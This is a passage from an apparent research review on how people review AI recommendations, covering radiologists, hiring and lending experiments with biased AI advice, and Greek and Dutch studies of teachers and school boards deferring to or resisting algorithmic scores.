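Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied people with much more training. They asked 227 professional radiologists to judge how likely patients were to have certain chest conditions. The radiologists always saw the X-ray, and sometimes also the patient's clinical history, an AI's predictions, or both. Some judged the same patients with and without the AI, usually at least two weeks apart. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

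The AI, a 2019 system trained on about 224,000 X-rays, gives a probability for each condition. It was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, the average distance between their estimates and the AI's shrank by about 18%, but their average accuracy did not improve. Seeing the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their error by 4%.

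The average conceals gains and losses that cancel out. The AI's predictions helped when it was confident that a condition was absent, but made the radiologists less accurate when it was unsure. To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner who combines all the evidence correctly. Their model uses *log-odds*, the logarithm of the chance that a condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent:

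log-odds after seeing the AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log-odds from the radiologist's own reading)

An ideal reasoner would give a weight of 1 to their own reading and a weight of 1 to the AI's prediction, counting only what the prediction adds to that reading. The radiologists gave their own reading a weight of 0.88 and the AI a weight of 0.26, which was far too little. The researchers call this "automation neglect", a form of algorithm aversion.

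The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own judgement, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose 20% of patients have a condition. After studying a patient's X-ray, a radiologist estimates the chance at 10%, while the AI's prediction is 50%. Because 50% is well above the usual 20%, the radiologist takes it as new evidence of disease and, with the weights above, raises the estimate to about 17%. But the AI's prediction may be based on a faint shadow that the radiologist has already examined and dismissed, in which case it adds very little.

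This second mistake explains how extra information can do harm. Agarwal and colleagues show that people whose only mistake is giving the AI too little weight still benefit from it, because they move in the right direction, but people who ignore the overlap can move in the wrong direction. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, the radiologists on average raised their estimates, while the ideal reasoner would have lowered them.

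Teachers could make the same mistake. A teacher reads an essay, notices some awkward phrasing and leans towards a low mark. The AI then suggests a low mark for the same reason. If the teacher treats this as a second opinion, the phrasing counts against the student twice, even when the teacher generally distrusts the software. A cautious reviewer could pass on bias in this way, though no experiment described here tested this with essays.

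Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist without AI. In England, Ofqual's rule against AI as the sole marker would stop exam bodies from using AI alone to mark regulated qualifications. Having people mark without AI would mean hiding the AI's suggestion from them in the cases it is unsure about.

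### What people and AI achieve together

The radiologists' results are not unusual. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

A negative effect means that the combination did worse than whichever partner, human or AI, performed better alone. This was the average result, although the combinations still outperformed people working alone. Combining the two brought gains when people were better than the AI, probably because they could tell when to ignore its advice. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone because people overrode good advice or followed bad advice.

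The losses appeared in decision tasks, such as classifying an image or forecasting an outcome, while results were significantly better in tasks where people created content, such as writing. Reviewing a suggested mark resembles a decision task, and rewriting a draft comment is closer to creating content. This might favour AI-drafted feedback over AI-suggested marks, but far fewer of the experiments covered creative tasks, and a teacher who only approves or rejects a finished comment is also making a decision.

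The meta-analysis measures performance, so it cannot show how much of the loss comes from over-reliance. Two teachers could do equally badly with an AI tool but would need different help if one accepted its incorrect marks and the other rejected its correct ones.

### Whether experts are less prone to over-reliance

Researchers disagree about how common automation bias is and whether expertise protects against it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviewed 37 studies of AI systems that help people interpret data and make decisions. Many of these systems explain their recommendations. Nine studies found automation bias and four did not. The effects were weaker when experts worked on tasks within their expertise.

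The count is rough, as the survey includes one study twice and weights small and large experiments equally. But the pattern makes sense. Ziadeh and Knoche note that specialists can often decide from the raw data, such as a patient's records, and so depend less on the AI's explanation. They also criticise experiments that give people unfamiliar tasks without real context. Someone who has never marked an essay has little reason to prefer their own mark to a computer's.

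The pilots were experts doing their own job, yet nearly all of them acted on a false alarm. Parasuraman and Manzey also found automation bias in experts. The radiologists, however, gave the AI too little weight, even though about 60% of them had used AI in their work before.

These findings are easier to reconcile if experts can know how to check advice but still not pay enough attention to do so. Pilots know how to confirm an engine fire, but they may act before checking because they are also managing a flight. The radiologists had no time limit and had the X-ray in front of them. The advice also differed in form, as the cockpit system indicated a fire while the radiologists' AI gave a probability. Because the studies differ in all these ways, comparing them cannot isolate the effect of expertise.

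The studies also define over-reliance differently. In the simulated flights, researchers counted how often people followed advice that was certainly wrong. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight people gave the AI across all cases. A radiologist can give the AI too little weight overall and still make mistakes in particular cases by following it. Similarly, an experienced teacher who says "I usually ignore the software" may be telling the truth and still need help with over-reliance.

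Of the radiologists, 48% became more accurate with AI. Later work that Agarwal and colleagues cite found that neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted who would improve, but that people with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more. If the same holds for teachers, a department's most senior markers may not be its best reviewers of AI marks.

### A teacher with 120 essays

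The simulated flights took a little over an hour in total, and the online workers spent about nine minutes on their ten tables. A teacher who spends ten minutes on each of 120 essays has 20 hours of marking, often done at the end of a working day. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that their task may have been too short to reveal the effects of fatigue. The extra work of correcting an error could matter much more to a teacher who has already marked a hundred essays than it did in these short tasks.

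The automated advice in the laboratory tasks also contained many mistakes. The aid in the simulator failed on 12% of events, and more than half of the suggestions in the annotation experiment were wrong. Reviewers tend to catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, so a teacher with a fairly accurate marking tool could miss a larger share than these experiments suggest. But the teacher has a whole term to learn where the tool goes wrong, while the participants had only one or a few sessions.

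Teachers marking essays also have no equivalent of the gauges, which were always right and which student pilots could check if they doubted the aid. A teacher who doubts a suggested mark of 12 can reread the essay and still be unsure, and experienced examiners may disagree with each other. This makes errors harder to catch. It also makes over-reliance harder to measure, because following the AI is not clearly a mistake when two careful people could defend different marks.

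It is unclear how a teacher's motives would change the results. Paying for accuracy made no significant difference to the online workers or to the radiologists, some of whom could earn a bonus of $120. But a teacher cares about the students, will see them again next week and may have to explain a mark to a parent. These pressures could lead to more careful checking, but they could also make it tempting to keep the AI's mark, which is easier to defend as impartial. Bengio and colleagues note that the strength of automation bias varies with the task, the interface design and whether people are accountable for the result.

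For fairness, the most important limit of these experiments is that none tested for selective adherence, which means relying on advice differently depending on whom it concerns. A wrong gauge reading or emissions figure harms no particular group, and an experiment can detect selective adherence only if the advice is about people.

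## Experiments that gave reviewers discriminatory recommendations

Most studies of whether reviewers correct discrimination are about hiring and lending. None of the experiments below took place in a school or involved marking students' work. But unlike the cockpit and X-ray studies, most of them gave reviewers advice about people, and the researchers knew which groups the advice favoured.

### Hiring and lending in Italy and Germany

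*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports a European Commission Joint Research Centre experiment with 1,411 professionals in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as "applicants", who added up sets of four numbers for five minutes and then played a game that measured trustworthiness. Each player received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back. The human resources staff later chose whom to hire for the adding task, and the bankers chose whom to lend to. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

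Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants, described by gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. A third decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "generic" AI, which used all six characteristics and favoured men and Germans. The rest saw grades from a "fair" AI that had no information about gender or nationality. The researchers told those who saw grades which kind of AI had produced them, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

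The professionals followed both systems equally often, but not very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Afterwards they rated the two systems as equally fair, despite what the researchers had told them. Those who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it. A school that wants to know how much its teachers depend on a marking tool should therefore not just ask them.

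Although the professionals relied only weakly on the AI, its bias still affected their choices. Without AI, they favoured women over otherwise similar men, and Germans over Italians. The preference for women disappeared with the fair AI, while the generic AI shifted choices towards men. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues on the same experiment, describes the result as discrimination against women. The longer report finds this reversal mainly among male professionals, and describes the overall effect as a smaller bias against men.

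The generic AI also increased the bias against Italians, while the fair AI did not change German professionals' bias against them. This fits the argument by Gillis and colleagues that hiding a person's group from the software does not correct a reviewer's beliefs about that group. But their argument does not explain why the same AI removed the preference for women.

Before the experiment, the professionals stated which kinds of applicant they preferred. Those who preferred women chose more women, and the link between stated preference and choice was about equally strong with the generic AI, the fair AI and no AI. If people had followed the AI mainly when its advice matched their preferences (selective adherence), the link should have been stronger with AI. Gaudeul and colleagues nevertheless conclude that professionals followed the generic AI more often when it favoured the kinds of applicant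 they preferred. Both findings can be true, because someone who prefers men will often make the same choice as an AI that favours men, even without looking at its advice.

Overriding the AI did not make the decisions more accurate either. The bankers got back about 109 units per loan without AI, 110 with the generic AI and 107 with the fair one. If they had followed every recommendation, they would have got back 120 with the generic AI and 115 with the fair one. The generic AI predicted better partly because it used gender and nationality, so a bank interested only in repayments would have reason to prefer it. But the researchers did not test the models on a separate set of applicants, which may have made both look more accurate than they were.

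The researchers then interviewed 13 of the professionals, seven of whom also joined group workshops. The interviewees were volunteers, so their views may not be typical. They saw their role as representing their employer and put the company's interests first when these conflicted with their own idea of fairness. A lecturer whose department worries about generous marking might similarly accept a harsh mark suggested by the AI.

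The interviewees were happy for AI to analyse data but less willing to let it guide decisions, and they thought people were better at judging qualities such as interview performance. They said they lacked feedback on whether AI-supported decisions had been right, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the research team's summary, supports this request and recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases.

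### Shortlisting equally qualified candidates

The applicants in the European study differed in education, income and interview scores, so the professionals often had a reason to disagree with the AI. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) used candidates whose work histories were about equally good. The researchers recruited people online in the United States and analysed 1,526 shortlists made by 528 of them. The shortlists covered 16 occupations, half well paid, such as nurse practitioner, and half low paid, such as housekeeper.

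For each job, participants had four minutes to read five men's résumés and choose three candidates. Two candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any shortlist that included him. The candidates' names and membership of student or heritage associations indicated their race.

Participants made their first shortlist without AI and the next three with simulated AI recommendations. One set of recommendations was neutral, one moderately biased and one severely biased. The moderate bias either matched or reversed the racial preferences of three real language models when ranking résumés. In the severe condition, the AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The researchers told participants they wanted to know whether AI recommendations resembled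 people's choices and saved time, and did not mention bias.

The table shows how often participants chose more White candidates than candidates from the other group.

| AI recommendations | Well-paid jobs | Low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favour White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Severely favour White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favour the other group | 25% | 23% |
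| Severely favour the other group | 9% | 14% |

With no AI or neutral AI, participants chose both groups at similar rates. With moderately biased AI, their choices matched its preferences almost exactly. For example, the AI favoured White candidates for well-paid jobs in about 74% of cases, and participants did so in 75%. Participants resisted severe bias slightly. When the AI always favoured one group, they chose that group 9 to 15 percentage points less often than the AI did. A few of the differences between rows are not statistically significant, including the rise from 54% to 70% for low-paid jobs, but overall the recommendations very clearly affected participants' choices.

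The 90% figure is the share of shortlists that were mostly White, not the share of chosen candidates who were White. Three of the four qualified candidates made each shortlist, so even a mostly White shortlist included someone from the other group. When 90% of shortlists were mostly White, each White candidate had about a 95% chance of selection, and each candidate from the other group had about a 55% chance. Without AI, everyone's chance was about 75%.

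A low opinion of the AI did not reliably protect people from its bias. Participants who said the recommendations were unimportant to them changed their choices by only about 4 percentage points when severe bias matched common stereotypes, such as favouring White candidates for well-paid jobs. Their choices changed by about 49 points when the bias went against those stereotypes, perhaps because they did not recognise this less familiar kind of discrimination. This analysis was exploratory, so the explanation needs testing.

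Wilson and colleagues also had some participants take an implicit association test (IAT) on race and social status before making their shortlists, while others took it afterwards. Those who took it first made choices that fitted stereotypes about race and status less well. They were about 13 percentage points more likely to favour Black or Hispanic candidates for well-paid jobs, and about 13 points less likely to favour Asian candidates for low-paid jobs.

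The test's effect differed significantly between well-paid and low-paid jobs, but none of the individual comparisons was significant, so the 13-point changes are only a trend. The analysis also included shortlists made without AI, so it does not show that the test helped people resist biased recommendations in particular. People's scores on the test did not predict their choices. If taking the test helped, it may have done so by making people think about stereotypes, which other bias-awareness training might also do.

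### Two models with different effects on the gender gap

Wilson and colleagues' candidates were equally qualified, so no choice between them was wrong on merit. Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022) had earlier used a task with correct answers in *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*. They gave online workers eight real professional biographies and asked them to pick the four people in a particular occupation. The other four worked in a similar occupation, so a worker might have to tell surgeons from physicians. Each set of biographies had equal numbers of men and women, and the researchers removed names as far as they could.

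Some participants worked alone. Others saw recommendations from a neural network, from a simpler "bag-of-words" model that judges a text by which words it contains, or from a program that chose at random. All the recommendations appeared in the same format, without explanations.

The researchers measured bias as the share of women whom participants correctly picked minus the share of men whom they correctly picked. This is close to the group gap but counts only qualified people whom the reviewer left out. In the table, a positive number means qualified women had the advantage, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant gap.

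| Who decided | Paralegals | Surgeons | Teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | +9* | −6 | +10* |
| Neural network alone | +11* | −7* | +3 |
| People with neural network | +3 | −3 | +2 |
| Bag-of-words model alone | +23* | −16* | +4 |
| People with bag-of-words model | +15* | −16* | +7 |

*Gaps are in percentage points.*

People who used the neural network showed no significant gender gap in their choices for any of the six occupations tested. Those who used the bag-of-words model favoured women as paralegals and men as surgeons. People working alone showed no significant gap for surgeons, so the bag-of-words model seems to have introduced that one.

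A company that chose between the two tools by accuracy alone would have chosen the bag-of-words model, which led to more gender bias. Depending on the occupation, people correctly picked 52% to 61% of the qualified candidates on their own, 61% to 70% with the neural network, and 66% to 75% with the bag-of-words model.

Participants were more willing to follow the bag-of-words model, even when it was wrong. They accepted 70% to 81% of its mistakes, compared with 50% to 66% of the neural network's. Peng and colleagues suggest that people found the simpler model's choices easier to understand, but the experiment did not test this. The researchers tested only one neural network, so the result does not show that neural networks reduce bias in general. Some of the differences in the table may also be due to chance, because people who saw random recommendations, which favour nobody consistently,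 still had a 13-point gap in favour of male surgeons.

### Errors that remain after the AI is gone

Reviewers who learn from a biased system may keep making biased decisions after it is withdrawn. Vicente and Matute tested this with an invented disease in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023). Participants looked at images of dark and light cells and diagnosed the disease according to which colour was more common. A simulated AI labelled most images correctly but was always wrong about those with 40% dark and 60% light cells. This systematic error was unrelated to any social group.

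In an experiment with 199 people, those who had the AI's help misclassified 35% of the cell images it mislabeled, compared with 6% among those working alone. After the researchers switched the AI off, its former users still got 18% of such images wrong, compared with 5% in the other group. They also tended to apply the AI's mistaken label to a type of image they had not seen before, with equal numbers of dark and light cells.

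In the next experiment, the error rate fell only from 37% to 33% after the AI was removed. Another group worked alone first and got 7% of these images wrong, but their error rate rose to 37% once they had the AI's advice, so practising without the AI did not protect them. About 81% of participants said they had noticed the AI making mistakes. The unassisted phase came straight after the assisted one, so these experiments cannot show whether such errors last for weeks or months.

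Asking reviewers to record their own judgement first may not prevent this learning. In one experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), participants judged whether sets of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy overall. They gave their own answer, saw the AI's and could then change theirs. Half the sets were more sad than happy, but the AI called about 65% of all sets more sad.

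Participants called about 50% of the sets sad before working with the AI and 61% in the last round with it, even though they gave each answer before seeing the AI's. Participants who saw other people's answers did not become more biased, though those answers were also less biased than the AI's. A teacher who marks every essay before looking at the suggested mark could similarly start to mark like the software over a term.

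### Differences between the experiments

The experiments define bias in different ways, which affects what their results can show about reviewers.

| Experiment | What counted as bias | Was there a correct answer? | Did reviewers know about the bias? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaudeul and colleagues | Choosing by gender or nationality between otherwise similar applicants | Yes, but reviewers could not see how applicants had performed | Yes, the researchers warned users of the generic AI |
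| Wilson and colleagues | Favouring one racial group among equally qualified candidates | No | No |
| Peng and colleagues | Correctly picking qualified women and men at different rates | Yes, the person's real occupation | No, they knew only that they could ignore the AI |
| Vicente and Matute (2023) | Repeating the AI's error on one kind of image | Yes, and reviewers could see it in the image | The researchers did not say, but many noticed mistakes |

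Results differed most between the European professionals, who mostly ignored the AI, and Wilson and colleagues' participants, who reproduced its preferences almost exactly. Much of this difference probably comes from the candidates each group saw. When four candidates are equally qualified, following the AI seems to have no downside, and its advice can settle the choice. The European professionals could see differences between applicants and had opinions about which differences mattered.

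The warning may also have made the professionals more cautious, but the experiment cannot show this because every group that used the generic AI was warned. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested the effect of a warning with the same kind of cell images as before. Among 198 participants, those who read that AI can be biased and make mistakes accepted its wrong label on about 17% of the relevant images, compared with 30% for those who did not. Once the AI was removed, the two groups' error rates were about 14% and 28%. In a further experiment, even people who had read the warning made more errors with the AI than people who worked without it.

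A warning can work well when people can check the AI's answer against the image. It helps much less when someone is choosing between two equally good résumés, because neither résumé shows that the AI prefers one race. Similarly, the European professionals knew that the generic AI favoured men, but not whether a particular man deserved his higher grade.

When bias fell in the hiring and lending experiments, it was seldom because reviewers had spotted and corrected a discriminatory recommendation. The fair AI reduced gender bias because its advice did not depend on gender. The generic AI's bias towards men partly offset the professionals' bias towards women, which made the average look more balanced without making either fair. The clearest sign of resistance came from Wilson and colleagues' experiment, where participants' choices were slightly less biased than the AI's severely biased recommendations.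 They still favoured the group the AI recommended in at least 85% of shortlists.

### How far the results apply to marking

The hiring results probably apply best to borderline marks. A teacher who cannot decide between 12 and 14 is much like someone choosing between equally qualified candidates, since both marks seem defensible and the AI's suggestion can determine which one is given. Any bias in the suggestions would then pass into the final marks. An essay that clearly deserves 15 is more like a cell image with a visible answer, and the teacher is more likely to reject a suggested 12.

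Hiring also forces people to choose between candidates. Wilson and colleagues' participants had to leave out one of the four qualified people, and the design made them favour one group or the other every time. A teacher can raise one student's mark without lowering another's, and can move only part of the way towards the AI's suggestion. The experiments therefore cannot be used to predict how many marks a student would lose because of a biased suggestion. They are more relevant to university admissions, where places are limited and reviewers compare applicants directly.

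Most of these reviewers could also see a person's group or guess it from a name. Anonymous marking would hide students' groups from teachers, but teachers could still copy the software's bias without knowing whom it harmed.

The European professionals had experience choosing applicants, but not predicting how many sums a stranger could do in five minutes, and their predictions without AI were no better than chance. Teachers know their task better, which may help them reject bad advice. But they may also have firm expectations about particular students, while nobody in these experiments had such expectations about the people they were judging.

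## Experiments on teachers and school decisions

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports the first experiment on whether teachers correct wrong marks that they believe came from an AI. The participants were 1,339 serving teachers in Greece, with about 20 years' experience on average.

### The same wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

Each teacher saw one exercise in their own field, such as mathematics or Ancient Greek, with a student's answer in five parts. A list next to the answer showed which parts were right and which were wrong. The exercise already had a mark of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. Some teachers saw an answer with four correct parts, which deserved 8, so the 5 was too harsh. The others saw an answer with one correct part, which deserved 2, so the 5 was too lenient. The researchers randomly told teachers that the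 5 came from either a colleague or an AI grading system. The teachers then gave their own mark.

Goulas and colleagues measured the distance between each teacher's mark and the fair mark. They call this the "grading fairness gap", although it does not compare groups of students. In the harsh case, a teacher who raised the mark to 8 had a gap of 0, and one who kept the 5 had a gap of 3.

| Suggested mark of 5 | Average gap, colleague's mark | Average gap, AI's mark | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
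|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.384 | 1.584 | +0.300 (0.104 to 0.496) |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.930 | 1.813 | −0.108 (−0.627 to 0.412) |

The researchers' headline result is that the gap was 22% larger when a harsh mark came from an AI. This is the adjusted difference of 0.300 as a share of 1.384. The adjustment accounts for the teachers' subject, county, age, education and experience, and for how generously they had marked an earlier exercise. The raw averages differ by only 0.2 points, or about 14%. Because the researchers assigned the labels at random, both figures are reasonable estimates of the same effect. When teachers believed that the mark came from an AI, the student lost between 0.2 and 0.3 points out of 10.

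The label had no detectable effect in the lenient case, but the confidence interval is wide, so teachers may have corrected the AI's leniency by half a point more or less than a colleague's. An analysis of both cases together found that the label's effect differed significantly between them.

Much of the error remained under either label. If every teacher had kept the 5, the average gap would have been 3, so about 46% of the harsh error remained under the colleague label and 53% under the AI label. In the lenient case, the figures were 64% and 60%. Goulas and colleagues describe this as strong anchoring, and it had a much larger effect than the AI label. They cannot say exactly how large the anchoring effect was, because every teacher saw a suggested mark, and some teachers may dislike giving marks as low as 2 whatever the suggestion.

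The averages also don't show how individual teachers behaved. Half the teachers could have corrected the mark fully while the other half left it alone, or all of them could have moved it halfway, and the average would be the same. A department that counted only full corrections would record a hit rate of about 50% in the first case and zero in the second.

By a rough calculation, this much correction would roughly halve the disparity caused by a biased tool. Suppose the AI marks 10% of group A's essays and 20% of group B's essays three points too low. On average, students in group A lose 0.3 points and students in group B lose 0.6, a difference of 0.3. If teachers left 53% of each error uncorrected, the difference would fall to about 0.16 points, or to about 0.14 if they thought the marks came from a colleague. This assumes that teachers leave correct marks alone and treat both groups alike,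 neither of which the experiment tested.

### Which teachers deferred to the AI

The AI label had a clear effect on harsh marks among teachers under 51 (0.46 points), those with a master's degree or doctorate (0.44), those who rated their technological skills highly (0.49) and those who taught humanities (0.53). The effect was small and could have been zero among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, those less confident in their technological skills and those who taught science and mathematics.

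A Monash University press release, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, describes younger, more educated and tech-confident teachers as the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark. The figures do not quite support this, because they compare how much error each group left under the two labels. A group could therefore show a large effect because it was unusually good at correcting colleagues' marks. Goulas and colleagues also advise caution because the confidence intervals for some groups overlap, including those for younger and older teachers. This evidence gives schools little reason to choose reviewers by age or technical confidence.

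### Whether teachers deferred because they thought the AI was competent

After marking, the teachers rated the original grader's ability, responsibility, fairness and intentions, and how well they understood its reasoning. Goulas and colleagues used these ratings in a *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of an effect occurs through an intermediate factor. For harsh marks, they attribute 73% of the AI label's effect to perceived ability and 47% to perceived responsibility. They conclude that teachers let the AI's harsh marks stand because they saw it as competent and accountable.

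The two percentages add up to 120% because the researchers estimated each pathway separately and the ratings overlap, so the percentages cannot be shares of a whole. The order of the questions is also a problem, because a teacher who has just left a 5 unchanged has a reason to call its source competent. Goulas and colleagues call this part of their evidence suggestive.

The average ratings also conflict with the explanation. Teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both cases, although the difference was smaller for harsh marks. The size of a pathway is the label's effect on the rating multiplied by the link between the rating and the remaining error. An AI label that lowered ability ratings could therefore increase the error through this pathway only if teachers who thought less of the grader corrected less. If teachers deferred to a grader because it seemed competent, those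 who thought less of it would correct more.

Teachers in the Greek experiment rated AI as less fair, competent and accountable than a colleague, yet deferred more to its harsh marks. Rigissa Megalokonomou calls this contrast the most surprising finding in an interview for *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026). Wilson and colleagues saw a similar contrast in their shortlisting experiment. The Greek experiment gives good evidence that the label changed teachers' marks, but the reason is unclear.

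### What the Greek experiment leaves out

The published analysis differs from the public plan. Goulas and Megalokonomou (2024), in *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations*, registered an experiment with 600 teachers in two groups, one for each label. They planned to measure how close the teachers' marks came to the first grader's. The registration does not mention separate subgroups for harsh and lenient marks. An effect that appears in only one of two unplanned subgroups is more likely to be a coincidence than a planned result is, but this one has a low enough p-value (0.003) to remain significant after a correction for testing two cases.

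Each teacher marked only one exercise, in a survey that typically took seven minutes. The checklist made the right mark easy to work out, so lack of knowledge probably does not explain why some teachers kept the 5. In ordinary marking, a teacher has to find the errors first. Goulas and colleagues note that ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue could make teachers rely more on the AI or more on their own judgement.

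All of the suggested marks were wrong, so the experiment cannot measure false alarms. A teacher who changes every mark could look like an excellent reviewer. The researchers also did not vary the student's gender, ethnicity or background, so they could not test for selective adherence.

### School boards and the Dutch benefits scandal

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested for automation bias and selective adherence in a school setting, using advice about teachers. Participants in the Netherlands imagined sitting on the board of a secondary school, which can include parents and other local volunteers. The board had hired three new teachers for a trial year and had to let one go.

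Participants saw a personnel officer's short written evaluation of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 predicting the teacher's future performance. The researchers told them that the score was 95% accurate and came from either an algorithm or expert consultants. One teacher had the lowest score, a 4, but another had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which evidence to follow. In the second and third studies, the teacher with the 4 had either a typical Dutch surname or the name El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan background.

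The table shows how often participants followed the score and dismissed the teacher with the 4.

| Study | Participants | Algorithm's score | Consultants' score | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (February 2020) | 605 members of the public | 11.5% | 11.9% | – | – |
| 2 (March 2020) | 904 members of the public | 10.8% | 9.5% | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| 3 (February 2021) | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% | 8.3% | 5.0% |

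*The surname columns combine both sources of the score and include only participants of Dutch descent.*

In every study, most participants followed the written evaluation. None of the studies found automation bias, and the civil servants in the third study were significantly less likely to follow the algorithm than the consultants.

Selective adherence appeared only in the second study, where participants dismissed the teacher with the Moroccan surname more often. The result is fairly weak, since it is statistically significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.042), which counts only a difference in the predicted direction, but not in a two-sided test (p = 0.083). Most of the difference came from participants who thought consultants had produced the score. They dismissed 12.9% of teachers with the Moroccan surname and 6.2% of those with a Dutch one, compared with 11.6% and 10.6% among participants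 who thought an algorithm had produced it. The contrast between the two sources could be due to chance, but the study provides little direct evidence that people follow algorithms selectively.

In the third study the pattern reversed, and the civil servants were less likely to dismiss the teacher with the Moroccan surname. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the main reason was the childcare benefits scandal. The Dutch tax authority had used an algorithm to select benefit claims for closer scrutiny, partly on the basis of nationality. Officials who checked the selected claims by hand wrongly accused many families of fraud, mostly families with dual nationality, and some families had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The Dutch data protection authority found that both the automated selection and the officials' investigations were discriminatory. The government resigned in January 2021, a few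 weeks before the third study began.

A third of participants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of an algorithm in government. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the consultants, a difference that was not significant. This supports the explanation for the civil servants' distrust of the algorithm, although people who had not heard of such systems may differ from the rest in other ways.

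The explanation for the reversed effect of surnames is less certain. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc acknowledge that participants may have wanted to appear unprejudiced, especially because a government-owned organisation ran the survey. They think it less likely that professional training made civil servants fairer than the public. No civil servants took part before the scandal, so the study cannot separate these possibilities.

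The teacher with the 4 always had the best written evaluation, and participants wrongly dismissed that teacher more often when the surname was Dutch. So if the scandal did change people's decisions, it did not make them treat the two teachers equally. Reviewers who have just heard about discrimination may similarly check some students' marks more carefully and miss errors in others'.

### Why the Greek and Dutch results differ

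Only the Greek experiment found extra deference to AI, and the type of decision may help explain why. A Greek teacher could move part of the way from 5 to 8, whereas a Dutch participant had to dismiss one teacher and keep the others. An influence of 0.2 or 0.3 points on a ten-point scale would seldom change a decision that most people made against the score anyway. The direction of the advice cannot explain the difference, because the Dutch score was also harsh on the person it concerned.

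The studies also differed in how they compared AI with human advice. Dutch participants read that the algorithm and the consultants were both 95% accurate, so they had similar reasons to trust either. Greek teachers saw no accuracy figures and compared the AI with an ordinary colleague. If they assumed that software adds up marks more reliably than a tired teacher, the label could have affected them even though they rated AI poorly overall.

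AI had also become more familiar by the time of the Greek experiment. Only 21% of participants who saw the algorithm's score in the first two Dutch studies knew that public bodies used algorithms, while 48% of the Greek teachers used AI at least once a week to prepare lessons. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warned that deference might increase as people got used to systems that work well. The two sets of experiments differ in too many ways for a comparison to test this, but the Greek task is much closer to reviewing AI marks than the Dutch tasks are.

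### How teachers grade without AI

A reviewer who rejects the AI's mark has to give another, and that mark may be biased too. Many of the Greek teachers thought human judgement was fairer because teachers can consider illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances. One asked how to grade a child who would be married off at 12 if held back a year. Such allowances may be humane, but they also give teachers' beliefs about a student more influence over the mark.

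Research on teachers' grading has found bias in both directions. *Discrimination in Grading?* (Bredtmann, Otten and Vonnahme, 2026) reviews experiments in which teachers marked work labelled with different student names. These typically found lower marks for ethnic minority students, although one found no difference. Results are more mixed in studies that compare teachers' real assessments of students with tests marked by examiners who do not know the student. In England, one such study found that teachers underrated Black students relative to White students but overrated some other groups. Another found that teachers gave minority students lower grades in English and higher grades in mathematics than the examiners did.

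Part of the disagreement may arise because a single test measures a student's knowledge imperfectly. If minority students score lower on average, a minority student with a given score is more likely to have scored above their actual level of knowledge than a majority student with the same score. A teacher who knows both students well may correctly give the minority student a slightly lower grade, and a researcher who treats the test score as exact would see this as bias.

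To avoid this problem, Bredtmann and colleagues compared the average gap between the two groups in test scores with the average gap in school grades. They used national survey data from 2008 to 2018 on pupils in Germany in grades 4 and 9, with 92,937 pupils for German and 81,022 for mathematics. They counted pupils as minority students if they or at least one parent had been born abroad.

On anonymous tests, minority students scored 0.62 standard deviations lower than majority students in German and 0.46 lower in mathematics. When their own teachers graded them, these differences shrank by 0.26 and 0.20 standard deviations. For minority students, this was worth about 0.2 points on Germany's six-point grading scale.

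About half of this advantage arose because minority students were more often in schools or classes with lenient grading. The rest may come from teachers adjusting their standards for disadvantaged students. The advantage in German was larger among teachers who said they demanded less from weaker students (0.32 standard deviations) than among those who did not (0.18). Majority students whose parents had little education also received higher grades than their test results implied.

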